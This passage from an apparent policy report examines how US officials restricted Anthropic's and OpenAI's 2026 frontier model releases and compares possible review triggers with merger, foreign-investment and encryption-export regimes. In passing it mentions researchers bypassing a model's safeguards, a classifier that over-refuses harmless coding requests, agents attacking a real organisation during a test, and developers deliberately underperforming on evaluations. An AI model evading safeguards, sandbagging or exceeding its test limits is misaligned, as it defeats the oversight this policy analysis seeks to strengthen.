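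Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research.

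Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days and the public shutdown 19. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts 18 days for the shutdown because he dates the return of public access to 30 June, a day earlier than Anthropic does.

### How an export rule shut down a model for everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export regulations under a 2018 statute. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an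 AI model before.

An export can take place entirely within the United States. If Calder employs a Canadian engineer in Boston on a work visa and gives her a copy of Heron's weights, the law treats this as sending them to Canada. This is called a "deemed export", and the rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Lutnick's letter applied this idea to the whole market. It required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person", wherever located (Bloomberg, 2026). Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. According to Mondaq, it has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship data. If Anthropic can identify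 foreign users when a similar order arrives, it might be able to keep serving Americans.

The June executive order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only the voluntary review, so it did not prevent any of this. Lutnick relied on export law that Congress had passed years earlier.

It is less clear that export law gives him this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Calder probably exports nothing when a customer sends Heron a question and reads the reply. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a customer never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on thousands of that model's answers. But the regulations don't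 treat releasing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

The letter also covered every foreign national, though it cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build cyberattack tools. But he notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

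No court ruled on the government's power to issue the order, so the government can use that power again. Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic never sued over the order.

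The legal case for export control is stronger for open weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But Calder would have to receive the order before publishing Heron's weights, partly because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

### OpenAI, 24 June to 9 July

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the government asked it to restrict the launch. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one for science and technology policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

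The Information reported that Sam Altman told his staff about the request on 24 June and said that agreeing to it was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. He also spoke that day to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The preview opened on Friday 26 June to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had told the government about the partners' participation, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the partners. Calder is only giving notice if it tells officials who its customers are, but it needs permission for each customer if officials can strike names off the list.

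OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, had not produced a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers in its tests. But it accepted that tests can't cover every use of a model, and gave this as one of its own reasons for releasing in phases. It still objected to government control over access as a long-term default, saying that such control keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

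CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

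OpenAI could probably have legally refused the White House offices' request, since nobody has pointed to an order or statute that compelled it to comply. But the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's models twelve days before Altman told his staff. At a House hearing in July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that expects an export order if it refuses may comply even though it has a legal right to refuse.

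### Were the decisions fair?

A developer can plan for an intervention, and correct a mistaken one, if it knows what triggers it, sees the evidence, knows the government's deadline for deciding, and can appeal the decision to someone else. Neither case met these four conditions well.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trigger | None in the letter; an unnamed official later described a "Mythos level" bar | None published; an unnamed source cited "Mythos-like" capability |
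| Evidence shown to the company | Spoken evidence by the evening of the order; joint review of Amazon's report afterwards | No specific fault reported; the concern was abilities that OpenAI had itself shown to officials |
| Deadline for the government | None; the order ran "until further notice" | None published |
| Way to appeal | A licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal against |

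The lack of a defined trigger for withdrawing a model did the most harm to Anthropic. Testers including the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the company warned that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. No frontier developer could safely launch a model if any jailbreak could justify withdrawing it, and if only serious jailbreaks counted, Anthropic needed to know how officials measured seriousness. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale.

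Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials were worried about something other than the safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. The government has not published its reason, so outsiders can't tell which danger the order addressed.

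Two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. Kessler later confirmed that BIS had not put its "is informed" letter through an interagency review. He said none was required, because the State, Defense and Energy departments have to sign off on licences but not on "is informed" letters.

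Officials treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, but OpenAI would have had a harder time challenging them in court. Anthropic had a signed letter that it could show a judge. If officials had delayed GPT-5.6 until September, OpenAI could have pointed only to a request that the White House said the company was free to ignore.

### What the interventions cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, so for many customers the shutdown meant 19 days of worse results rather than a complete loss of service. Even that is costly in this market, because 19 days is about two-fifths of the 49 days for which the median leading model stays ahead.

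Cyber defenders lost more, since Mythos 5 existed to help them find flaws. American organisations regained access first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. If one of those partners wrote software for hospitals or water companies, the order delayed security repairs to those systems. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

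Foreign companies also learned that Washington could cut off their access to an American model overnight. A hospital in Lyon that builds its records system on one now has to keep a second supplier ready. Some companies will choose a model whose weights they can download, because an export order can't switch off a copy on their own machines. That could push customers towards the models that governments find hardest to control.

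Rasser wants remedies between doing nothing and a complete shutdown, and the eventual fix for Fable 5 was such a remedy. The new classifier blocks suspect requests and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, while Fable 5 handles everything else. Anthropic could not have trained the classifier in 90 minutes, but officials could have asked that weekend for a cruder block on all security work and left Fable 5 available for other uses.

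### Was this licensing?

Lee (2026) reached the conclusion in his title, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, on 29 June, while GPT-5.6 was still in restricted preview. He had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but OpenAI's experience suggested it was not. An administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. Conner was still using the phrase in October.

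The government says it was responding to a specific security concern. Officials had let Fable 5 launch without objecting, whereas a licensing agency would have required a licence first. They acted when companies brought them evidence of a fault, and lifted the order after Anthropic addressed it. Sacks denied that the administration wanted control over the industry, and said the earlier feuds with Anthropic had nothing to do with the decision. Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so officials had some reason to take a reported bypass seriously.

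This is a reasonable defence of the decision to act on Fable 5, though not of the way officials did it. It works less well for GPT-5.6. The government asked for limits before launch because of what the model could do, with no reported fault in its safeguards. OpenAI waited while officials tested the model, and released it to the public once officials were satisfied. In practice that is very close to licensing, even if OpenAI had no legal duty to wait.

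"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what developers of Mythos-level models faced in late June 2026. Less capable models needed nobody's agreement. For the few developers it covered, the arrangement was in one way worse than a licensing law, which would have told them how to apply. The White House can point out that OpenAI was free to say no, but when Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down after officials first called, the export order arrived the same afternoon.

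## How do other fields review only the risky cases?

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had no published trigger or deadline for government review. American companies usually have both when they merge, sell a business to a foreign investor or export encryption software. Most of these deals and products go ahead with little or no examination, and officials concentrate on the ones that look dangerous.

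### Mergers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) are both responsible for stopping mergers that harm competition. Until 1976, companies could merge before officials had time to study the deal. Even when officials later proved in court that a merger was illegal, established legal principles often kept judges from breaking up the combined company, according to the agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act so that the agencies could review mergers before they took place.

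The initial sorting depends mostly on the value of the deal. From February 2025, companies generally had to file only for deals worth more than $126.4 million, a threshold that rises with the size of the economy. For some deals, the filing requirement also depends on the companies' sales and assets. After filing, the buyer and seller wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. If the agencies don't respond in that time, the companies may complete the deal.

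An agency that wants to know more must send a "second request" for documents and data before the wait ends. Once both companies have substantially complied, it usually has another 30 days. If it doesn't act by then, the deal can go ahead. To block a merger that the companies won't abandon or change, the agency has to persuade a judge.

Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the year to September 2025, and the agencies could send a second request in 1,944 of them. Of those, they opened an initial investigation into 189, or 9.7%, and sent second requests in 41, or 2.1%. The wait ended without even a preliminary investigation for the other 90.3%, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. The agencies took action against 18 deals that year, five of them in court.

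Deal size decides who must file, but it is a poor guide to which deals are harmful. None of the 195 deals worth $200 million to $300 million drew a second request, while four of the 286 deals worth $150 million to $200 million did. Officials have to read the filings to find the harmful deals. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. A judge blocked the deal, and the companies gave it up.

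The two agencies spent about $462 million on all their antitrust work in 2025 and collected $564 million in merger filing fees. In their report, they don't say how many staff review filings. The length of a full investigation is also hard to establish, because the agencies publicise few outcomes. Akin (2026), a law firm that tracks these investigations, finds that they are getting shorter.

The system depends on honest filing. In 2025 the agencies received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed. The DOJ is suing the investment firm KKR, which it accuses of altering and withholding documents and sometimes not filing at all. The agencies have trouble getting enough information even from honest companies. In February 2026 a federal court struck down a longer form introduced a year earlier, so the agencies had to return to a nearly 50-year-old version that they consider inadequate.

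Harmless deals can also wait longer than they need to. The agencies may end the 30-day wait early, and they did so for 1,107 deals in 2019 but only eight from 2022 to 2024.

### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine departments and White House offices led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It does so under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Biden used for his AI reporting rule.

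Most filing is voluntary. It is compulsory for certain investments in companies that make critical technologies, and for some deals that would give a foreign government a substantial interest in a business involved with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbour", which means the committee and the president will not normally reopen it unless the companies made a material misstatement or broke their commitments. A deal that nobody files can go ahead, but the committee may review it years later and the president may order the buyer to sell.

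Companies can file a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. After the review, the committee may investigate for up to 45 more days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

CFIUS handled 140 declarations in 2025, 51 of them compulsory, and 207 notices. It investigated 114 of the notices, or 55%, a far higher share than in merger control. Companies leave many safe deals unfiled, so the deals CFIUS reviews are riskier on average.

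Few of these cases end in a ban. Presidents made nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025. The committee more often clears a risky deal on conditions, as it did for 15 notices in 2025. It may require a company to keep its computer networks separate from the investor's, store equipment only in the United States, or appoint a government-approved security officer. Conditions let useful deals proceed, but somebody has to check compliance for years. The committee was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025, and its agencies made 40 site visits that year.

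Reviews can take longer than the deadlines suggest. Companies withdrew and refiled 51 of the 207 notices, which restarts the clock. Most withdrawals came after the committee had identified a risk and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's terms, so they could hardly insist on the original deadline. By law, the clock also stops when government funding lapses, and the lapses affecting 2025 cases totaled more than 120 days. According to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the long shutdown in late 2025 probably increased refilings and reduced inquiries into unfiled deals.

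The committee searches news reports, commercial databases, public tips and classified reporting to find those deals. It identified thousands of possible cases in 2025, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The number of dangerous deals it missed is unknown.

Unlike the agencies running the AI framework, CFIUS publishes how many cases it handled, how long they took and how they ended. The law keeps individual filings confidential, and some of CFIUS's findings are classified. The committee doesn't publish how many staff it has, but it acknowledges considerable staff shortages during the funding lapses.

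### Encryption exports

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Exporters could generally sell only products with short keys, often 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the number.

American software companies complained that foreign competitors were already selling products with stronger encryption, and online shopping needed secure payments. The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules in 1996. In 2000 it allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review.

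The old limits were meant to deny foreigners strong encryption, but they did lasting damage to Americans' security too. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the controls again in 2010. For most mass-market products, it replaced the 30-day review with an electronic registration and yearly reports, and companies could export as soon as they registered. Self-classification is now the default, according to BIS's *License Exception ENC*. The exporter works out which category a product belongs to and can sell it abroad without asking permission, except to a few embargoed countries.

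For more sensitive products, the company must file a classification request. An official at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the request. If BIS has not objected within 30 days, the company may export. It can usually ship to buyers in listed countries, mostly allies, as soon as it files.

The Bureau of Industry and Security rule specifies which products are sensitive, often with numerical thresholds. For example, network equipment with keys longer than 80 bits needs a request if it can encrypt at least 250 megabits of traffic a second. An engineer can check both figures against the product's specification before anyone contacts the government.

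A company must file a new request when it changes a product's encryption functions, but not when it issues a routine patch. If the only change is a longer key, the company only has to report the new length to the Bureau of Industry and Security. These rules keep officials from reviewing the same product after every update.

BIS has two ways around its 30-day deadline. It can put a request on "hold without action" for any reason needed to classify the product accurately, and the days on hold don't count towards the 30. It can also demand more technical information after the 30 days, and suspend or revoke the permission if the company doesn't answer.

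The encryption caseload is harder to establish than the merger caseload. A federal paperwork estimate, *2025 Supporting Statement 0694-0137* (2025), appears to put it at about 750 self-classification reports and 200 half-yearly sales reports a year. BIS's annual report does not include how many classification requests it receives or how long they take. There is also no separate staff figure for encryption. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, and that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

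Waiting times for ordinary export licences give some idea of how much time these shortcuts save. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 38 days in 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A slowdown at the bureau delays every shipment that needs a licence, but exporters who can classify their own products don't have to wait.

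### What keeps the work manageable

| Feature | Mergers | Foreign investment | Encryption exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | Value of the deal, sometimes size of the companies | Companies' own judgement, with compulsory filing for some sensitive deals | Published product categories |
| Closer examination | 41 second requests from 2,006 reported deals | 114 investigations from 207 notices | Classification requests for sensitive products; number unpublished |
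| Clock | 30 days, then usually 30 more after companies answer a second request | 30 days for a declaration; 45 plus 45 for a notice | 30 days |
| If officials do nothing | The deal may go ahead | An unfiled deal may go ahead but stays open to review; the law requires an answer to a filing | The product may be exported |
| Reserve power | Suing over a deal, including one below the filing threshold | Reviewing an unfiled deal and ordering a sale | Demanding information; suspending or revoking permission |

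The first screen takes little government effort because companies do most of the screening themselves. They know the price of a deal, the investor's nationality or the length of an encryption key, so they can usually tell without an official's help whether they must file.

Officials then have to choose which mergers to investigate, because there is a deadline and a merger can go ahead by default if they don't act. An FTC lawyer with fifty filings and thirty days can't investigate them all, but can investigate one without having to write decisions clearing the other forty-nine. If every merger needed written approval, the agencies would need far more staff or would fall behind.

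Officials can let doubtful cases through if they have the power to act later. Antitrust law applies to every merger, whether or not the companies had to report it, and two of the 18 deals that the agencies acted against in 2025 had never been reported under the Act. Without that power, Congress would have to set the filing threshold low enough to catch almost every harmful deal, and the agencies would have to read many more harmless ones.

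### Does the comparison work for AI?

Reserve powers would work for Heron as a paid service, but not once Calder has published the weights. Congress introduced merger review because completed deals were so hard to undo, and the release of open weights is even harder to undo. An agency that misses a bad merger can still sue, so letting a case proceed when the agency doesn't respond is safer for mergers than for weights.

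The first screen is harder to copy, because nobody can read a model's abilities from a specification the way they can read a key's length. But some of the encryption rule's categories don't depend on a number, and these are a closer precedent. The rule requires a classification request for encryption products that can attack or disrupt networks, and for some tools that automatically analyse network weaknesses. This supports De Mooy's proposal to publish the kinds of ability that would bring a model into review.

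Even so, the maker of a hacking tool knows what the tool is for. Calder may have trained Heron to write ordinary software and discovered its hacking skill only in testing, or a customer may discover it after release. Some changes to a model are also harder to classify than software patches. De Mooy notes that further training with little computing power can change what a model can do, so an exemption for routine updates could let a much more dangerous version of Heron escape review.

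A CFIUS-style safe harbour would cause problems for the same reason. Suppose officials clear Heron and an outside researcher later finds a way around its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Calder has neither lied nor broken a promise, so under CFIUS's usual terms the government could not reopen the case. Without any protection, though, Calder could face a sudden shutdown over a trivial fault. A law could let officials reopen a clearance when serious new evidence appears, as long as they show it to Calder.

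AI review does have one advantage, the small number of frontier models. In the earlier made-up example, officials receive 40 notices a year and each full examination takes 150 person-days. At the merger agencies' rate of 2.1%, they would examine fewer than one model a year. At CFIUS's 55%, they would examine 22, which would take 3,300 person-days. Neither rate is a sensible target for AI, but with so few notices an agency could read every one carefully. It could also give an explicit answer on each open-weight release without creating the queue that would form if every merger needed one.

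Developers would still have to file honestly, and the penalties in American AI laws are weaker than those for merger filings. A company that breaks the merger filing rules can owe up to $53,088 a day, which would exceed California's $1 million maximum for a violation of its AI law in 19 days. New York's penalty for failing to file an ownership statement is $1,000 a day.

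## Which features of a model could trigger a review?

To know whether a review law applies to Heron, Calder needs a plain fact about the model that it can look up before anybody tests it. The price of a merger is this kind of fact, because the companies know it before they file anything. American developers currently have no such fact to go by. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, accuses the Trump administration of regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria", though the White House denies that companies need its permission.

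### Training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand processors would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a year, and ten thousand would reach California's threshold of 10^26 in the same time. At optimistic 2024 rental prices, the computing for one training run would cost about $7 million at the EU's threshold and $70 million at California's.

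Engineers can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. If Heron has a trillion parameters and Calder trains it on 33 trillion tokens, the total is about 2 × 10^26.

Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. Because these are only loose correlations, Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and opposed using it to decide which safety measures a model needs. But compute has practical advantages. A developer can deliberately do badly on a test, but using less compute to stay under a threshold gives it a worse model unless it also improves its methods. A cloud company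 can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Compute is also expensive enough to keep most start-ups and universities below the threshold.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that compute thresholds were likely to fail. No government had explained why it chose its threshold, and small models were improving quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. She also criticised the US threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. One model had already used six times that much compute without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training set.

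Training after a model's main run soon mattered more than Heim and Koessler had assumed. They had noted that it usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and they doubted that it would let a model skip generations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which drew much of its skill from this later training and from reasoning for longer at run time. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported, industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of total compute. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

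Run-time reasoning is hard to fit into a threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes many attempts at each problem, and no existing threshold counts the operations spent on those attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a law did count them, the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, depending on how long each let it run. Extra run-time compute can improve a weak model only so much. According to the same paper, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal run-time compute.

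Distillation can also keep a model below the cut-offs. Suppose Calder trains a small model, Egret, on Heron's answers, using 6 × 10^24 operations. Egret falls below both cut-offs, but it exceeds both if the law also counts the training of Heron, the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teachers, as the European Commission does, and warns that developers could hide much of their work if they may leave out abandoned branches of a training run. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would count only the main run. A rival that distilled Heron through the paid service might not know how much compute Calder had used, and so might be unable to calculate the total. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the EU could still classify such a model by its benchmark results.

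Compute thresholds also catch models with little hacking skill. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold, and OpenAI released it two years before any model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Proposals for international agreements don't settle where danger begins either. The four proposals with numerical limits in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

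Outsiders have trouble counting the models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more and another 22 that Epoch could not rule out. Epoch rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. In tests, its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator would need the developer's or the cloud company's records to tell whether a model near the threshold is above it.

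The number of models above compute thresholds will probably grow quickly. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario, 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by 2030. For the EU's threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models by the end of 2028. Both forecasts date from early 2025 and count only training compute.

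An agency could reduce its workload by raising the compute threshold, but better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute each year. The models it stopped reviewing would then be more capable than the ones the law was written to catch. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gives a reason to move the threshold in either direction. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts to cover the top share of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures. This would keep the number of models under review from growing without limit, but a model just outside the top share could still be able to break into a hospital's computer systems.

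Compute still gives governments early warning, which few other features do. Caputo (2025), a working draft, explains that regulators could track the resources going into the largest training runs and roughly predict what kind of model would result. Regulators get less warning as progress shifts to other methods, but a training run as large as Heron's would still stand out.

### The size of the developer

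A law that regulates companies rather than models needs a way to measure company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Auditors can check past spending against a company's accounts, but plans are easier to disguise. Legislators would not have to revise a spending threshold as often as a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

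They compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. An AI company can fail in similar ways. A spy on the staff might steal a training method, or dozens of small models might together do what none could do alone. Measuring any single model's compute would not reveal either danger. A spending trigger also avoids giving companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which they would have if only finding one brought them under the law.

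This argument strongly supports year-round duties on security and record-keeping. It gives less support for using the threshold to choose models for review, because the threshold covers everything a large company makes, including Calder's program for summarising documents.

The main objection is that danger can come from firms that spend far less. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 training run would cost $70 million, which is 7% of the sample threshold. Salaries and failed experiments would add a lot to that, but a company could still pass California's compute threshold while spending well under $1 billion. Adapting a downloaded model costs even less, since fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Foreign developers are even harder to cover. A Chinese company may spend enough to qualify, but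 American officials can't easily audit it, and American attackers can still download any weights it publishes.

A company could also divide its spending among affiliates, so the law would have to count spending across the whole corporate group. Lawfare reported in 2026 that the executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules have legal force. It proposed that those rules bind every frontier developer, which would still require someone to define which companies are frontier developers.

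A law that applies only when a developer exceeds both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, as California's mostly does, covers fewer harmless models, but it also misses any dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold or comes from a developer below the revenue threshold. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the law would miss fewer dangerous models but require reviews of many more harmless ones.

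### How the model reaches its users

Publication of a model's weights is easy to check but would be a poor trigger by itself. Most downloadable models are too weak to threaten a water company, and the trigger would have missed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept closed. Publication works better as a reason to set a lower capability threshold for models that already look capable, since nobody can recall the weights. The rule would have to apply again when a developer publishes the weights of a model it has been selling as a service. Otherwise, Calder could have Heron cleared for sale in April and publish it in June without another review.

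Hooker notes that a model connected to tools, such as search or other software, outperforms the same model alone, and that access to current information matters particularly for hacking. Calder can tell officials which tools it supplies with Heron, but customers can connect others. A trigger based on tools would therefore mostly encourage Calder to let customers connect the tools themselves.

Reduced safeguards look like a more obvious warning sign, but a rule based on them would have missed Fable 5 in June 2026. That model was public, and Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards. The rule would instead have covered its counterpart, Mythos 5, which went only to selected defenders.

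The number of users is a better measure of the risk from accidents than of the risk from attacks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union has a high impact on the market, which is one of several criteria the Commission may consider. A failure in a model used by thousands of companies disrupts many of them at once. But an attacker needs only one account. Calder also won't know how many customers Heron has until after the release that officials wanted to examine.

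### What buyers will use it for

A legislator worried about power stations might want to review the models that power stations buy. Officials could easily tell which models qualify, because the contracts name the buyer. The review would also cover one real danger, that a model put in charge of pumps or breakers makes a mistake.

A review triggered by a model's intended use would cover the wrong models if the danger comes from attackers, who don't announce their plans. A criminal who uses Heron against a water company would probably sign up as an ordinary customer, while officials examined the program that the company bought to summarise its paperwork. If the review delayed the sale of a security tool, the criminal might get it before the company did.

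Rules based on how a model is used also tend to cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, seriously considered until March 2025, that covered AI systems with a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a small business could have needed a formal impact assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media. A rule for models "used in critical infrastructure" could similarly cover a dam operator's spelling checker. A developer could avoid the rule by selling through a reseller or forbidding infrastructure use in its terms. If it publishes the weights, there may be no sales contract to inspect.

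### Changes since the last review

Developers revise their models constantly, so a law has to define when a revised model counts as a new one. It can't rely on names, because developers choose them. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, but it accepts that some variants of this kind are significant in themselves.

Added compute is easy to record but can badly understate how much a model has changed. Suppose a law requires a new review when a developer adds 10% to a model's training compute, which for Heron is 2 × 10^25 operations. A round of fine-tuning that took 1% would not count, nor would ten such rounds if the law measured each one separately. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. One of the international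 proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 operations for later training.

A model can change a lot while keeping the same name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's industrial range, which the first version never did. But a full review of every update would be unmanageable. Heim and Koessler suggest repeating evaluations periodically and whenever a developer introduces a new model family. A law could also require a short retest after any change to the training, tools or safeguards, and a full review only if the results changed. If the periodic evaluations have fixed dates, a developer can't avoid them by splitting one large update into several small ones. None of these measures would cover an outsider who fine-tunes Heron's published weights.

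### Incidents

Harm is the most direct evidence of risk, but it comes too late to prevent the first attack. An incident can still prompt officials to reexamine a model already on the market before another incident occurs.

The line has to be well below catastrophe. The Monterrey break-in would fall far short of what New York counts as a catastrophic risk, and yet a near miss of this kind is the best time to re-examine a model. Other events could justify a new review too:

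- a model attacks a real organisation during a test, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face
- somebody finds a repeatable way around the safeguards that unlocks serious hacking abilities
- a thief copies the weights of a model that reviewers had cleared only as a paid service

Popular models will turn up in more attacks because more people use them, so a review should depend on what the model contributed to the attack. Investigators would have to show that it carried out an important step, and a newspaper's description of the attack as "AI-powered" would not be enough. They will miss some cases, because the developer has no logs when an attacker runs open weights on his own computers, and a developer that doesn't monitor its service has little to report. Victims and CISA should therefore also be able to start a review.

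### What a cheap feature can decide

| Feature | Known before release? | Who can check it | Wrongly includes | Misses | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, even before training | Developer; cloud company | Large models that are poor at hacking | Small reasoning models; distilled models | Train on a larger model's answers |
| Developer's spending | Yes | Auditors | A large company's harmless products | Small and foreign developers | Divide spending among affiliates |
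| Open weights | Yes | Anyone | Weak downloadable models | Powerful closed models | Get clearance as a paid service, then publish |
| Tools or reduced safeguards | Yes | Developer; outside testers | Versions for approved defenders | Public models with safeguards that fail | Leave customers to add the tools |
| Number of users | No | Developer | Popular, harmless services | A single attacker | Spread users across several products |
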